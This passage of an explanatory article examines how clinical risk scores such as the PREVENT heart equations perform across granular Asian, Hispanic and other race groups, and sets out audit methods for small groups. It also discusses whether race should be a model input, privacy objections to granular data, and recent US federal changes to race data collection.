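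In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced the PREVENT equations, which do not use race. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, tested them on 361,778 primary care patients, again in northern California. They concluded that the equations were well calibrated, with small differences between granular groups, but the detailed results are more mixed. For heart attack and stroke, they measured the calibration slope, which is 1 if observed risk rises in step with predicted risk and lower if it rises more slowly. The slope was 0.86 for Asian patients as a whole, but ranged from 0.71 for Filipino patients to 1.01 for Asian Indian patients. The slopes for Hispanic groups were all close to 1.

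Predictions can be too high for everyone even when the slope is near 1. For all cardiovascular disease, including heart failure, the slope for Asian Indian patients was 0.99, yet predicted risk was significantly above observed risk in every granular Asian group. The ratio of predicted to observed risk ranged from 1.23 for Japanese patients to 1.54 for Chinese patients. Some of this excess may come from the method, since Yan and colleagues seem to have compared ten-year predictions with events over an average of about eight years. But Japanese and Chinese patients had similar follow-up, so that can't explain much of the difference between their ratios.

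Yan and colleagues also compared Filipino and Mexican patients, who had similar ages, blood pressure, cholesterol and rates of diabetes. The equations overestimated risk for Filipino patients but not for Mexican patients. This fits the Boston finding that patients with the same features can have different risks depending on their group.

Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups*, studied 542,848 members of the Kaiser Permanente health system in southern California. They report the C-index, a version of AUROC for events that happen over time. It is the chance that, of two patients, the one who has the event first also had the higher predicted risk. For the simpler version of PREVENT, the C-index ranged from 0.738 for Vietnamese patients to 0.806 for Chinese patients. Among the broad groups, it ranged only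 from 0.757 for Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander patients to 0.773 for Asian patients, with White patients at 0.764.

The intervals around most of the granular results overlap, so this is weaker support than it looks for the claim that variation is larger within coarse groups than between them. Lum and colleagues' correction gives a fairer comparison. The table applies it, with sampling errors taken from the published 95% intervals.

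| Groups compared | Measured standard deviation of C-index | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Seven granular Asian groups | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| The same groups without Chinese patients | 0.009 | 0 |
| White, Asian and Pacific Islander | 0.008 | 0.003 |

Variation among the Asian groups is still larger than variation among the broad groups, but all of it comes from the equations performing better for Chinese patients. The other six groups differ by no more than chance would explain. Au and colleagues call the differences in C-index modest, but Kaiser Permanente's news release, *Study evaluates heart disease risk prediction across Asian ethnicities*, describes "substantial variation" in how well the equation predicted risk.

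Calibration shows a different pattern. With the simpler equation, the predicted-to-observed ratio varied about as much among the granular Asian groups (1.04 to 1.39) as among the broad groups (0.84 to 1.18). With the fuller equation, which adds blood sugar, a urine test and neighbourhood deprivation, it varied more among the broad groups (0.63 to 0.96) than among the Asian groups (0.83 to 1.07). Whether variation within coarse categories exceeds variation between them therefore depends on the measure, as it did in 3 of the 12 comparisons in Boston.

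The California studies all found that heart-risk equations tend to overestimate risk for Chinese patients. The results were less consistent for Vietnamese patients. The older equations were about right for them, but PREVENT predicted too many events in both later studies, so a group's results can change with the score. The studies by Rodriguez and Yan are not fully independent, because they share authors and a region and may share some patients.

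Evidence for Hispanic groups is weaker. Yan and colleagues found C-indices of 0.80 to 0.82 for all cardiovascular disease and no clear differences in calibration slope, but half of their Hispanic patients were in a mixed "other" category that could hide differences. None of the three studies subdivides White or Black patients, so none tests the Boston results for Brazilian, Russian or Cape Verdean patients.

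## What should change in fairness audits and data collection?

Movva and colleagues recommend that hospitals and other providers of health data collect and release patients' self-reported granular race, and that researchers report a score's performance for both granular and coarse groups. Where only coarse data exist, they advise caution, because an audit that finds no gap between coarse groups is inconclusive, and one that finds a gap may understate how much performance varies. They think the same is true in the many other fields where researchers usually study inequality using coarse categories.

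### Audits of small groups

Following this advice can take more patients than one hospital has. What matters most for a false negative rate is the number of patients with the outcome. If a score misses 20% of them, an auditor who wants a 95% interval of plus or minus five percentage points needs about 250:

0.2 × 0.8 × (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 246

An interval of plus or minus ten points needs only about 61. The table applies the stricter requirement to the Boston data, on the assumptions that every group has the average outcome rate, visits are independent and the auditor can test the score on every visit.

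| Outcome | Outcome rate | Visits needed | Granular groups with enough visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitalisation | 45% | about 550 | 26 of 26 |
| Critical outcome | 6% | about 4,100 | 10 of 26 |
| Revisit | 3% | about 8,200 | 5 of 26 |

Two of the five groups in the last row are the patients who gave only "White" or only "Black". Repeat visits by the same people would raise the requirements. More years of data and data from several hospitals would help.

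Audits should report groups with too few patients for a precise estimate, along with their intervals. Leaving these groups out would bring back the problem that granular audits are meant to solve. If a score's miss rate for Cuban patients could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, readers can see that nobody yet knows whether the score works for those patients.

Error rates also depend on how common the outcome is in a group, so an audit needs to report calibration as well. The simplest measure of calibration is the group's average predicted risk minus its actual outcome rate, with the sign kept. This uses every visit, including those without the outcome, which makes it practical for small groups. For the 1,466 visits by Brazilian patients, the difference for hospitalisation would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so an overestimate of five points would be easy to detect.

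Another way to cope with small numbers is pooling, in which a small group's estimate draws partly on data from other groups. In its simplest form, the estimate is a weighted average:

pooled rate = *w* × group's own rate + (1 − *w*) × coarse group's rate

*w* = *T*² / (*T*² + *S*²)

*T* is the true standard deviation among the granular groups, and *S* is the standard error of the group's own rate. Suppose *T* is five percentage points, and a score misses 50% of all Hispanic/Latino patients who return to the emergency department but 70% of both the Cuban and the Puerto Rican patients who do. A Boston test set contains about 16 returns by Cuban patients, so *S* is 12.5 points, the weight *w* on the group's own rate is 0.14, and the pooled rate is 53%. It contains about 290 returns by Puerto Rican patients, so *S* is 2.9 points and the pooled rate is 65%.

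A more elaborate method, from *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), estimates how well a model performs for subgroups defined by combinations of attributes such as race, sex and age. An estimate for older Korean women, for example, can draw on results for other Korean patients and for other older women. On two public datasets and several partly simulated ones, this was considerably more accurate than measuring each subgroup separately, especially for small subgroups. The method also provides confidence intervals, and tests of fit that help identify which attributes drive the differences in performance.

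Pooling can obscure failures in an audit because it pulls every small group's estimated rate towards the average. If the score really does miss 70% of returning Cuban patients, a pooled figure of 53% nearly hides the problem. Auditors should therefore publish the unpooled rate as well.

### Race as an input

Auditing a score by race doesn't require the score to use race, and the Boston regressions did not use it. Whether a score should include race is a separate dispute that Movva and colleagues leave outside their paper's scope. They point out, however, that the simplest way of including it, adding a constant to the score for each granular group, would not remove all the gaps.

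Adding a constant to the score of every patient in a group doesn't change their order, so the group's AUROC and AUPRC stay the same. For the six patients in the earlier example, adding 0.69 to a logistic regression's score would double everyone's odds. The predicted risks would rise from 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.95, 0.82, 0.57, 0.46, 0.33 and 0.18, but AUROC would still be 0.875.

The constant does change the results that depend on a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the hospital now also flags the third patient, who was later hospitalised, so the false negative rate falls from 50% to zero, while the false positive rate stays at 25%. But the average prediction, which was already too high at 43% when only 33% of the patients were hospitalised, rises to 55%.

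Including race in a model changes how people are ranked within a racial group only if it alters the weights of other features. This can happen through interaction terms, or because retraining the model with race included shifts its other weights. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (2024), Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Pierson studied a case where such a change helps. Family history is an important predictor of colorectal cancer, but these data are less reliable for Black patients. The researchers found that a model without race underestimated Black participants' risk, and that including race helped to correct this.

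Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of Black patients and 20% of White patients have a family history of a cancer, and that the risk is 6% with such a history and 2% without. White patients' records are complete, but half of the Black patients with a family history have no record of it. Of every 100 Black patients, 90 then have no recorded history, but 10 of those 90 do have a family history, so the average risk among the 90 is 2.4%. For White patients with no recorded history, the risk is 2%. If the two groups are the same size, a model that omits race estimates about 2.2% for all patients with no recorded history, which is too low for the Black patients and too high for the White ones. An interaction between race and recorded family history would fix both errors, whereas a constant adjustment for race would also raise the estimate for Black patients with a recorded history, which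 is already correct.

Better family histories would also fix the errors without using race, which is part of the case for race-free scores. Race is a poor stand-in for biology, and adjusting for it can build unequal treatment into a score's predictions. If doctors admit Brazilian patients less readily than equally sick patients from other groups, a model that includes granular race will predict a lower "risk" of hospitalisation for Brazilian patients, and a hospital that uses those predictions to plan its beds will keep the inequality going. Granular race would also be hard to use because so many patients give only a coarse label.

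Scores that omit race have become more common. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a kidney-function equation that omits race, and the PREVENT heart-risk equations followed in 2023. A similar change is now happening less deliberately in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people and for most people with kidney failure. Medicare rates dialysis centres by comparing their patients' deaths with the number a formula predicts. The formula uses race and ethnicity, but Medicare stopped collecting that information from new kidney patients in July 2025.

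Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) describes a simulation of removing race and ethnicity from the formula, using data on 6,895 centres from 2017 to 2020. With no change in care, 27% of the centres with the highest shares of Black patients moved into a better category, and about 15% of the centres with fewer disadvantaged patients moved into a worse one. These shifts suggest that the current formula predicts fewer deaths among Black dialysis patients than among otherwise similar patients, and so holds their centres to a stricter standard. Whether that standard is fair is debatable, but Medicare could not easily check either version of the formula without race data. As of November 2026, it had not made clear how it would calculate future ratings.

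### Objections to granular data

Detailed race data make it easier to identify people. A hospital may have only one Honduran patient of a certain age with a particular rare disease, and anyone who knows those facts could find the rest of that patient's record. For this reason, Movva and colleagues published no comparisons for diagnoses with fewer than ten cases in a granular group. A hospital can also run an audit internally and publish only the totals.

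Protecting privacy is harder for official statistics, which are open to everyone. In the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses, the Census Bureau protected privacy by swapping the records of similar households that lived near each other. In 2020 it added random noise to detailed counts. A recent federal ban rules out both methods, according to Georgetown CCF's *Data privacy concerns could mean less race and ethnicity data* (2026), and the bureau may respond by publishing less detail on race.

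Self-reported race is also inconsistent, since people may describe themselves differently at different times and in different places. Movva and colleagues leave open how to design data collection and analyses that allow for this. Random errors in labels usually make gaps look smaller, so a gap that an auditor finds despite them is probably an underestimate. For example, if a score misses 40% of Brazilian patients and 20% of other White patients, but a quarter of those recorded as Brazilian are actually other White patients, the measured miss rate for Brazilian patients is 35%. Errors that depend on a patient's health or language could make the gap look larger or smaller.

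Any fixed list of categories also loses information. The Boston data have a single race field, so a Black Dominican patient's record cannot show both identities separately. Some researchers fear that the combined race and ethnicity question the US government adopted in 2024 could similarly obscure detail in statistics on Afro-Latino people. Letting patients choose several labels, and storing each answer, avoids much of this loss. Analysts can still merge the answers into broader categories later, but they cannot recover detail that was never recorded.

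The hardest objection is that the categories are vague. "Korean" may refer to a birthplace, a language or a grandparent, and the meaning of race differs between countries. An audit can tolerate some of this vagueness. A hospital can find that a score misses too many Korean patients without knowing why, as long as the label identifies many of the patients the score misses. But to fix the problem, the hospital needs to know the cause. If the problem is that nurses and patients don't share a language at triage, a finer race category will not help, and the hospital should record language and provide interpreters.

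### Federal policy

Federal agencies follow the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) common standard for race data, Statistical Policy Directive 15. The standard is partly meant to "ensure the comparability of race and ethnicity across Federal datasets" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*, 2026). OMB replaced the 1997 version in March 2024 (OMB, 2024). The new standard combines race and Hispanic ethnicity in one question, adds a Middle Eastern or North African category, and makes detailed categories the default. The standard form has checkboxes for Chinese, Korean and Puerto Rican, for example, but Brazilian and Cape Verdean respondents have to write their answers in.

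Agencies have been slow to adopt the standard. In September 2025, OMB (2025) postponed the deadlines but confirmed that the revisions "continue to be in effect." Agencies now have until September 28, 2029, to change their forms. Their plans, originally due in September 2025, are due in March 2027 after a second extension by OMB (2026). New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that Mark Calabria, an OMB official, said the first delay gave agencies more time "while we review" the changes.

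In May 2026 the Census Bureau dropped its plan to use the new standard in the 2027 American Community Survey, its largest survey, and went back to the 1997 categories, citing OMB's latest extension. Meeta Anand of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights objected that the reversal wasted years of research, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026). The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by OMB's director, Russell Vought, calls the directive "a more elaborate apparatus for classifying citizens by race" and argues that finer categories generate more grievances. OMB has not said whether it shares that view.

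Medicare has gone further and removed race questions from some forms. On July 16, 2025, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) changed the form that dialysis centres and other providers complete when a patient's kidneys fail. CMS (2025) lists race, ethnicity, and country or area of origin or ancestry among the removed fields, the last of which was a source of granular data. In its request for the change, CMS cites President Trump's executive orders on "gender ideology" and on diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. A spokesperson later called race questions on enrolment forms "unnecessary regulatory burdens", according to Talking Points Memo's *The Trump Admin's War on Data Is Compromising Major Health Advancements*.

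Three kidney organisations asked CMS to restore the questions. In their *Request to Reinstate Race and Ethnicity Data Collection*, they write that the data showed Black Americans are nearly four times as likely as White Americans to develop kidney failure, and that Black and Hispanic patients under 65 are less likely to start dialysis at home or get a transplant. A task force from two of these organisations had recommended removing race from the kidney equation. The two positions are consistent because a score can omit race while researchers use race data to check which groups it serves badly.

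CMS also took race and ethnicity off the enrolment forms for private Medicare plans from January 2026. It had adopted detailed categories for these forms only in 2022, the year government inspectors criticised Medicare for relying partly on an algorithm to infer people's race. The National Health Law Program (2025), an advocacy group, complains that CMS gave no explanation and skipped the public comment period that the law requires. CMS's *January 2026 Enrollment Form Changes FAQ* (2025) tells plans that still have the old forms to submit the answers as "form left blank" or "I choose not to answer".

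In September 2026 the Census Bureau (2026) proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the once-a-decade census, which has covered race in some form since 1790. The bureau argues that a count meant to divide seats in Congress among the states should be "colorblind", and that questions about "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race" could distort it. Contreras (2026) reports in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* that the bureau also expects a shorter form to encourage more people to respond. The bureau could still ask about race in other surveys or get that information from government records. Civil rights advocates object that officials would then have more power to decide a person's race.

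Health researchers mainly fear losing the population counts by race that they need to calculate rates. *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data*, from the Federation of American Scientists, gives the example of heart disease, which killed about 85,000 Black and 520,000 White Americans in 2023. The death rate was 21% higher for Black Americans, but researchers can't calculate that without population counts. Surveys would also suffer because many use the census as a benchmark, according to Grossi's *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (2026). The public submitted more than 100,000 comments before the November 2 deadline, and the bureau must report its planned topics to Congress by April 2027. Lawsuits are likely, and a new administration could reverse the plan in 2029, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes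 to the census* (2026).

A hospital can still repeat the Boston study with its own patients and registration records despite these measures. The greater loss is in national data, because Medicare's kidney records cover nearly every American who starts dialysis and so can include enough people from small groups to audit a score that no single hospital could. Without a shared standard, hospitals' categories may also differ too much to combine.

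Hospitals also have less legal reason to check their risk scores for racial disparities. In 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services ended its disparate-impact rule, under which an organisation that took federal money could be liable for a practice that harmed one race group more than others without adequate justification, even if the harm was unintended. Such a rule could cover a risk score that misses more patients in one group. The administration argued in Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 that this kind of liability all but forces institutions to consider race to protect themselves. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, but intent is hard to show when a score does not use race.
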